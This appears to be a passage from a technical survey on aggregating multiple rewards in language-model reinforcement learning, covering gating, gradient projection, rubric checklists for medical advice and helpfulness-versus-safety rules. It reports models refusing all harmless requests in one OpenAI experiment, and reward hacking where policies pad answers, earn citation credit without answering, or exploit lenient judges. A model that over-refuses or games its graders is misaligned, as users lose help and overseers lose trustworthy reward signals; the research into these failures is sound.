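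At NVIDIA, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on accuracy at 1 and lowered the weight on length for a 7B model. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. Over-length responses on AIME clearly increased only at 0.25. This is probably because a response that exceeds the limit loses the length reward, so extra reasoning raises the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the weight on length. At a weight of 0.5, it would have to raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points, and longer reasoning helps that much on few problems.

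A gate removes the reward for being brief and wrong. The easy reward counts only if the important one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{important}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the group of eight, gating both the format and length rewards leaves the guesses with a reward of 0, the same as the attempts that ran out of tokens. The right answer then has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts have −0.38 each.

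The gate also changes when a longer response is worthwhile. With equal weights, a short right answer earns 2 and a long right answer earns 1, so going over the limit raises the expected reward only if it more than doubles the chance of being right. That is impossible when short responses solve a problem 90% of the time, but when they solve it 10% of the time, a long response only needs to succeed more than 20% of the time. The gate should therefore relax the limit mainly on hard problems, as it did for the 7B model (AIME is the harder benchmark in this table).

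| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | MATH accuracy | MATH over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

Across all five maths benchmarks, the gate raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% but left GRPO's at 68.3%. With the gate, lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect, as each reduction increased the number of responses that exceeded the limit.

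A gate can still fail on problems the model finds easy, because when every answer in a group is right, brevity alone determines the update. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.7B model a bonus for brevity only when its answer was right. The model scored 88.8% before this training. One run finished at 84.4% accuracy with less than half the original tokens, but another run with a different random seed collapsed to 59.6%. This bonus kept growing as responses got shorter, whereas NVIDIA's all-or-nothing length reward put no further pressure on responses already under the limit.

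Lee and colleagues also adjusted the reward for wrong answers according to their length. All three of these runs collapsed, even the one with a weight of only 0.01. They conclude that such penalties are a structural cause of collapse. Three collapses in three runs, compared with one in two, is weak evidence for that. (Their published formula also penalizes short wrong answers, while their analysis assumes a penalty on long ones.)

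Gates can also make an easy skill harder to learn, because the model gets no credit for it until it succeeds at the difficult one. Liang and colleagues multiplied the rewards, which has a similar effect. On a difficult science test, one of their three models followed the required format 37.95% of the time after training on the product and 77.46% after training on the sum, with the same accuracy. The other two models showed no such gap.

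*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of one team's training logs, recommends gating secondary rewards behind correctness instead of normalizing them alongside it. None of the team's four GDPO variants beat its gated baseline. One of the four combined GDPO with gates, the combination that gave NVIDIA its best results, but that run also ran out of memory.

### Dropping conflicts or projecting them away

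GD2PO, which Liu and colleagues developed at Alibaba, starts from GDPO's separate advantages and drops responses on which they conflict. The strict version drops any response with a positive advantage for one reward and a negative one for another. A softer version calculates how much of the signal survives the addition:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_k\right|}$$

Here $A_k$ is the response's advantage for reward $k$. The ratio is 1 if all the advantages point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. GD2PO leaves a response out of the update if its ratio is at or below a chosen threshold. It also makes a smaller update for prompts on which it drops many responses.

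In the group of eight, each short guess has an advantage of −0.38 for accuracy, +1 for format and +1 for length. The strict version drops all three guesses, so training no longer encourages them. The softer version gives them a ratio of 0.68, so it keeps them at a threshold of 0.5 and drops them at 0.8. But the strict version also drops a correct answer that is too long if its advantages have opposite signs. A developer who cares more about accuracy than length would want the model to learn from that answer.

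In tool calling with rewards for accuracy and length, the strict version beat the better of GRPO and GDPO by 1.3 to 1.7 points on each of three models. These gains are uncertain because the strict version's scores had standard deviations of 1.6 to 5.0 points across five runs.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, deal with conflict in the gradients instead. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a reward fastest. ORPG calculates one for each reward. If the secondary gradient $g_a$ points partly against the primary gradient $g_p$, ORPG removes the opposing part:

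$$\tilde g_a = g_a - \frac{g_p \cdot g_a}{\lVert g_p \rVert^2}\, g_p$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with an accuracy gradient of (2, 0) and a length gradient of (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (1, 1), which halves the progress on accuracy. Projection changes the length gradient to (0, 1), so the update becomes (2, 1) and progress on accuracy is unaffected, at least for a small step. When the gradients don't conflict, ORPG partly evens out their sizes so that one doesn't dominate.

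A 4B model trained with ORPG averaged 66.66% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, up from 65.52% before training, and used 19% fewer tokens. Average accuracy was 60.69% with GRPO, 59.35% with GDPO and 60.26% with GD2PO, and responses were much shorter with all three.

Projection explains little of this lead. ORPG compares lengths only among correct answers, which acts as a gate, and it doesn't divide the length scores by their standard deviation. When Fang and colleagues kept both features but added the two gradients without projection, accuracy was 66.04%. Projecting conflicting gradients without equalizing their sizes gave 66.15%.

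### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which keeps the sum but updates the weights during training. With $K$ rewards, the weight of reward $i$ is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

$S_i$ is larger when the reward's average is low compared with the others', $V_i$ when its scores vary more relative to their average, and $P_i$ when it has stopped improving or is falling. If accuracy averages 0.09 and the other two rewards average 0.94 each, using $S$ alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.61 and the others 0.20 each. A short wrong guess would then earn 0.39 instead of 2, and a long attempt would be worth making if it succeeded more than 13% of the time.

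The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. DRBO is an earlier method, and the version tested here raises the weight of rewards that have recently improved.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

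Each result comes from a single run. AMRP's accuracy was 60.72 with its default constants and ranged from 54.45 to 59.09 with other settings, so its improvement over the untrained model is uncertain. Its lead over fixed weights is much too large for such variation to explain.

AMRP improved both the correctness and citation rewards in a task where models answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. Under fixed weights, a model could earn the citation reward without answering the question. In one case, the model cited the right document but described a government department when the answer was a person's name, Rob Davies. AMRP raised Qwen3-4B's correctness score from 38.38 to 43.70 and its citation score from 63.69 to 74.56.

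In maths, though, the choice of method depends on how much accuracy matters. AMRP has the highest accuracy, but its average across all three scores is 66.75, compared with 75.35 for fixed weights. If format and length count equally, AMRP beats fixed weights only when accuracy counts for more than about 51% of the total, and beats DRBO only when it counts for more than about 73%.

AMRP can't make this judgement. It favours whichever reward is lagging, important or not, and before training, format lagged well behind accuracy. Developers who want to favour accuracy have to build that preference into AMRP themselves. Liang and colleagues postpone the choice by training a separate policy for each reward within one model and mixing the policies when the model writes a response, with weights set by whoever runs the model.

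## Clinical checklists in which minor points outweigh the critical one

Adding three rewards together was enough to make short wrong answers to a maths problem score higher than serious attempts. In medicine, where no program can check the answer, one reward may add up the verdicts of thirty small graders. The policy then has many more ways to make up for failing the critical one.

### A reward built from a checklist

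In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a rubric, a checklist of criteria for that prompt. A learned judge decides which criteria a response meets, so each criterion acts as a small grader. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual recipe at the data company Scale AI. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

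Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response that misses an essential criterion can therefore more than make up for it by meeting four optional ones, which have a combined weight of 1.2.

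They also had the judge read the whole checklist and give a single score from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, and they warned that fixed sums "can be brittle". The weighted sum still became the more common choice.

When the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, the weights alone don't determine how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence is its weight times the average gap between the judge's scores for responses that meet it and responses that don't. Suppose an emergency referral has a weight of 10, but the judge's scores for it are tentative and the gap is only 0.3. A reminder to drink water with a weight of 5 and a gap of 0.9 then counts for more, by 4.5 to 3. Equalizing the gaps doesn't reliably fix this. With one judge, it lowered the share of response groups ranked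 entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gaps.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured how the weighted sum affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts whose rubrics mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. They then tested it for coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers held out of training. These criteria cover whether the response gets the decision right for the person, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

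Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

After training, the model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times their previous length. One answer only advised calling 911 after 2,165 characters. Another user wrote only "My baby has a fever" and got 10,890 characters in reply. That answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which is that the referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

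The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test added 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the needless test and the deletion are no bigger than noise. If the effects add, an answer that loses its key recommendation but names one more relevant item without analysing it scores about six points higher.

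Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Appropriateness was still only 25.3 after the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness scores from a different evaluation judge, GPT-5.6-luna, were lower throughout but also fell, from 33.7 to 14.4. A strong KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little. A weaker penalty left appropriateness at 27.9.

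### Groups of criteria that must all hold

The study's remedy, ProRubric, changes how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model sorts the checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause describing something that voids the group whatever else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria if the response meets them all and the failure clause doesn't apply, and otherwise earns nothing. This works like the gates on format and length rewards, except that every criterion in a group is a gate for the others.

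Here is a small invented checklist for the prompt "My father's face is drooping and he can't speak properly." The first three criteria form a group about what to do, which has a failure clause for urgent advice that is hard to find. The other four form a group about explaining the condition. The numbers in brackets are advantages, calculated with the three answers as a GRPO group.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long, no call | Long, call buried |
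|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services now | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Note when the symptoms began | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give no food or drink | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stroke is the likely cause | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scans to expect | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Possible treatments | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk factors | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Weighted sum** | 46 | 0.67 (−1.07) | 0.78 (−0.27) | 1.00 (+1.34) |
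| **Grouped, with failure clause** | 46 | 0.52 (+1.41) | 0.48 (−0.71) | 0.48 (−0.71) |

Under the weighted sum, the short answer that sends the father to hospital gets the lowest reward, below an answer that never mentions calling for help. Grouping the criteria reverses this order, but only because the first group is worth 24 points and the second 22. One more five-point criterion about explaining the condition would again rank the answer that omits the call higher, because the group scores are still added together.

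Real rubrics can be less favourable than this one. In one training prompt, a user had neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted the prompt's 32 criteria into groups worth 59 points for urgent care, 118 for possible causes, 36 for tests and 20 for clear communication. A response that fails on urgent care and passes everything else still gets 174 of 233 points, or 0.75, while one that passes only on urgent care gets 0.25.

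Other methods go further by letting the result on one criterion change the credit for others. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, cancels the credit for the answer and all the other criteria if the judge confirms a listed pitfall. *RUBAS* (2026) gives a whole dimension of an agent's safety rubric a penalty score if the agent breaks one non-negotiable criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the scores before combining them, using a graph of which criteria depend on which others.

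### How much the grouping recovered

The table gives the medical results for the 4B model. Apart from the untrained model, each row averages three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
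| ProRubric with a small KL penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 |

ProRubric beats the weighted sum on both measures, but its appropriateness is still 17 points below the untrained model's. Its answers remain long, at 9,800 characters on average, because adding material for another group still raises the reward. Combining ProRubric with a small KL penalty looks like a better compromise, since it keeps about half of the gain in coverage and loses only six points of appropriateness.

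Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered most of what ProRubric recovered, which is good evidence that the weighted sum itself caused harm. The all-or-nothing rule seems less important. Giving partial credit within each group scored 36.3, and the single overall score that Gunjal and colleagues had already tried matched ProRubric in medicine. ProRubric had a clearer advantage on science questions, where it recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. The alternatives that kept the original criteria recovered at most 3.2.

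The edit test also shows a limit of ProRubric's reward. Naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and a needless test lowered it by 5.8, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2. Perhaps many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the group containing that recommendation, so deleting it could not lower their scores further.

The study's highest appropriateness score came from a method that didn't use the rubric as a reward. The researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate responses released with the training data, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and coverage was about level with ProRubric's. As in PROF, which uses step scores in maths, the grader only selected what the model learned from. The comparison is imperfect because the model was copying answers it hadn't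 written. Its accuracy on medical exam questions also fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

### Models did the scoring

The physicians wrote the criteria, but the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded these answers, with no clinician grading them. On a separate set of responses that physicians had labelled, the model's agreement with physicians was nearly as high as their agreement with one another (0.62 against 0.65). The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, which could have favoured the method, but using groups written by another model changed appropriateness by less than two points.

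Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse after training, but they reached almost opposite conclusions about the same science answers. The trained model's science answers were more complete but more repetitive and less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness to be worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The judges also disagree about whether ProRubric's medical answers are better than the untrained model's.

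### A judge that misreads the rubric, and a rubric that leaves things out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) had reported a similar reversal in May, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and explained it differently. They distinguished two ways a rubric score can rise without the answers improving. The judge may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit things that matter.

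To measure the first, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses but never contributed to the reward. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the policy's newly earned credit, weighted by criterion, all three panel models rejected.

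With the weak judge, the wrongly credited share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Requiring all three panel models to reject a criterion makes these estimates conservative, though the panel can still make the same errors as the judge it is checking.

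Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the right statement. The most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was accepting one half of a two-part criterion. This is a reason for caution about ProRubric, which gives one verdict on a whole group of requirements. With a weak judge, a policy might earn a group's full weight by meeting only part of it.

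Judge errors probably contributed to the ProRubric study's results as well. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a model from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. Training on the weighted sum raised that share to about 45%. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed how much damage a single flaw in a judge can do by adding a bonus for answers that contain self-praise. The model trained with the bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

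A stronger judge didn't remove the second problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the reference panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

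Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to how the rubrics assign weight. About 90% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% went to the absence of errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated.

The two explanations are compatible. Regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so omissions can't explain the whole loss. But most of it remained after regrouping, and ProRubric's failure clauses work partly by adding prohibitions that the checklist lacked.

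*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the usual rubric score as recall, the share of wanted content that the answer includes, and adds precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$. An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.2 earns 0.33, while one with 0.5 on both earns 0.5. With a plain average, the first answer would score higher, 0.55 to 0.5.

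With the usual rubric reward, the trained model's medical answers beat the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time, according to GPT-5.4. Adding two general criteria, for necessity and correctness, raised the win rate to 4.3%, and increasing the weight on criteria about what to avoid raised it to 8.5%. Using the harmonic mean raised it to 68.0%, though recall was slightly lower, at 32.5 instead of 35.7.

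### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step, their method ignores a random share of a prompt's criteria and calculates the weighted sum from the rest. It scores all the responses in a GRPO group on the same subset, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time.

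The experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, was the held-out grader. With the full rubric, the 8B model's held-out score on a difficult part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the 8B model's average held-out scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

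| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together, so that no near-duplicate remains to reward the same trick, added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the held-out score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with none dropped. The peaks were close, at 31.5 and 31.2 in medicine, so a developer with a held-out grader could get much the same result by stopping early. Most of the results come from single runs. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, for the 4B model, and when Yang and colleagues repeated that run, it scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2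 without dropout.

The method may also be a poor fit for checklists with one critical point. Suppose two responses each lead their group by six points, one because it meets a single criterion worth six and the other because it meets six criteria worth one each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average three points, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second 1.2. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisiest for responses whose advantage rests on one heavy criterion. Such a response may have met that criterion through a trick, but the criterion could also be a critical one, such as an instruction to call an ambulance. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout, but they haven't tested this.

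## Helpfulness graders against safety graders

Safety and helpfulness can favor the same response, as when a medical answer tells someone to call an ambulance, but they conflict on other requests. Suppose a user asks how thieves break into cars with keyless entry. The user may own such a car or want to steal one. A model could give working instructions, refuse flatly, or outline the common methods and explain how to guard against them. A grader that scores how fully the response does what the user asked will rate the instructions highest, and a safety grader will rate the refusal highest. Neither grader has made a mistake, so the aggregation rule determines which response the model learns to give.

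### Switching between the graders

Meta trained the chat version of its model Llama 2 with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) suggests that the tension between the two aims could confuse a single reward model, which would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better response. Meta combined the helpfulness score $R_h$ and the safety score $R_s$ with a switch:

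$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is marked as risky, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The helpfulness score never counts on marked prompts, so an informative refusal earns a higher reward than a bare one only if the safety grader scores it higher. Meta's safety grader may have done so, because Meta asked in its guidelines for safe responses that explain the risks and add further information where possible.

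On unmarked prompts, the safety score replaces the helpfulness score only when it is below 0.15. In Meta's safety tests, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. On unmarked prompts, the other 45% would have received their helpfulness score. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses, but it would also replace the helpfulness scores of a larger number of harmless ones.

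### Limiting harm on average

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treated harm as a limit instead of a second score to maximize. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. The team at Peking University then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

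The policy has to maximize its average reward while keeping its average cost $\bar C$ at or below a limit $\ell$. A multiplier, $\lambda$, sets the price of harm, so that in effect each response earns $R - \lambda C$. The multiplier changes during training:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C - \ell)$$

In their last round of training, Dai and colleagues started with $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a limit of −3. Suppose recent responses have an average cost of −1, which is 2 above the limit. Then $\ln \lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.083. If the average cost is still −1 at the next update, $\lambda$ rises to 1.18. If the average cost then drops to −4, $\lambda$ falls to 1.13, and helpfulness counts for more again.

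After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's responses harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Human evaluators also found the new model much more helpful. Each round added new preference data, and the later rounds included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses, so the multiplier can't account for all of the improvement.

Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by replacing it with seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, the lowest and highest values improved one objective at the expense of the other, and values of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. Safe RLHF also optimizes a weighted sum at any single update. Its advantage is probably that the weight adjusts as the policy becomes safer, while a developer using a fixed weight has to guess a good value in advance.

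The limit applies only to the average cost across responses. Dai and colleagues first applied it to every response, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every response meets it. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average −3, so they meet the limit even though one of them is very harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. Such a guarantee would still depend on the cost model, whose accuracy at telling safe responses from harmful ones was 96% in the first round but about 85% in the next two.

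### Adding scores for stated rules

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried to replace most human safety labels with written rules after the human labels caused problems. When rating responses to self-harm requests, some annotators preferred those that gave a US hotline number, which is no use in other countries. The first model trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the test set, and so had a perfect safety score. Its training data contained too few refusals that annotators had ranked low.

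Under the new method, a written policy assigns each kind of request a short refusal, a sympathetic refusal or a full answer. A language model then estimates the probability that various simple statements about the response are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". The reward adds these probabilities, $\phi_i$, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

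$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

OpenAI fitted the weights to artificial examples with a known ranking. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above the forbidden content. For each pair, the fitting procedure applies a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

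which disappears only when the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives forbidden instructions 3 and a polite refusal 0.5. The rules then have to favour the refusal by at least 3.5.

A plain sum can therefore put safety first, provided that someone sets the weights after measuring how much the helpfulness model favors complying over refusing. The refusal's lead is only as reliable as the examples used to fit those weights. If the policy learns to write instructions that the helpfulness model scores at 5, an advantage of 3.5 will no longer be enough for the refusal to win.

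The table gives results from evaluators on OpenAI's research team, who did not know which model wrote each response. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | No forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

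The rules have the best F1, but this measure treats the two kinds of failure as equally bad. A developer who thinks a percentage point of forbidden content is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusal would do better with the human labels. The rules' lead over helpfulness training alone is also small here, though it was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. There, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, passed 85.7% of responses after helpfulness training alone, 95.2% with the rules and 98.8% with the human labels.

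### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI later moved away from training models either to comply or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows why with two requests for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. Both ask for the same information, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other is slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

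In the new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, the graders score what the response contains instead of whether the model was right to refuse. The reward is a product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that fully follows the content policy, 0 for a serious violation, and in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

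The product needs this second kind of helpfulness. If only direct help counted, a flat refusal would have an $h$ of 0 and get no reward, the same as dangerous instructions with an $s$ of 0. If a policy wrote only these two kinds of response, the reward would not favor the refusal.

The product also works as a veto only when $s$ is 0. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 earns as much as a perfectly safe one that is half as helpful, so the policy can still trade a borderline violation for more help.

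OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3. Outside reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

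The controlled test is the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. An automatic grader also rated the safe-completions model in that test more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. Unlike the reviewers' preferences, though, these scores were almost certain to rise somewhat, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety education 2, and the new reward had encouraged such additions.

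GPT-5's unsafe responses tended to be milder than o3's. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

None of these results shows that multiplying the two scores is better than adding them. The controlled test also changed the example responses that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not report a run that adds the same two scores.

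### One question under four rules

Suppose that, of the three answers about keyless cars, the working instructions score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, the flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, and the outline scores 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows what each answer earns, with the winner in bold. The limit is a safety score of at least 0.5 for every response. The last column shows the safety score the instructions would need to win.

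| Rule | Instructions | Refusal | Outline | Instructions win at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.75** | above 0.5 |
| Switch, marked prompt | 0.1 | **1.0** | 0.9 | never |
| Switch, unmarked prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.15 |
| Limit on each response | barred | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.54** | above 0.54 |

The outline wins under most of the rules. The switch gives the most protection against a mistaken safety grader when someone has marked the prompt, and the least when nobody has. The drawback of its protection on marked prompts is that the refusal beats the outline.

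With a weighted sum, the instructions score highest if safety has less than a third of the weight, the outline if it has between a third and five-sixths, and the refusal if it has more than five-sixths.

Safe RLHF sets a minimum for the average safety score, so a policy can mix safe and dangerous answers. If the minimum is 0.5, the most helpful policy gives the outline half the time and the working instructions the other half. Its average helpfulness is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for always giving the outline. Raising the minimum to 0.9 makes the outline the best choice every time. In practice, the average covers many prompts, so safe answers to harmless questions can offset dangerous answers to risky ones.

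### Whether one number is enough

All four methods reduce the scores to one number before updating the policy. Researchers disagree about how much a single number can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) study a claim they credit to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of one numerical signal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claim that maximizing a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence. They assume that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and treat learning with several objectives as a special case.

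Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also object that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises, like the balanced sketch that lost to the rigorous proof or the friendly analogy under every weighting. This is a good argument against weighted sums but not against single numbers, because a product of the graders' scores is also a single number and can select a balanced response that no weighted sum would.

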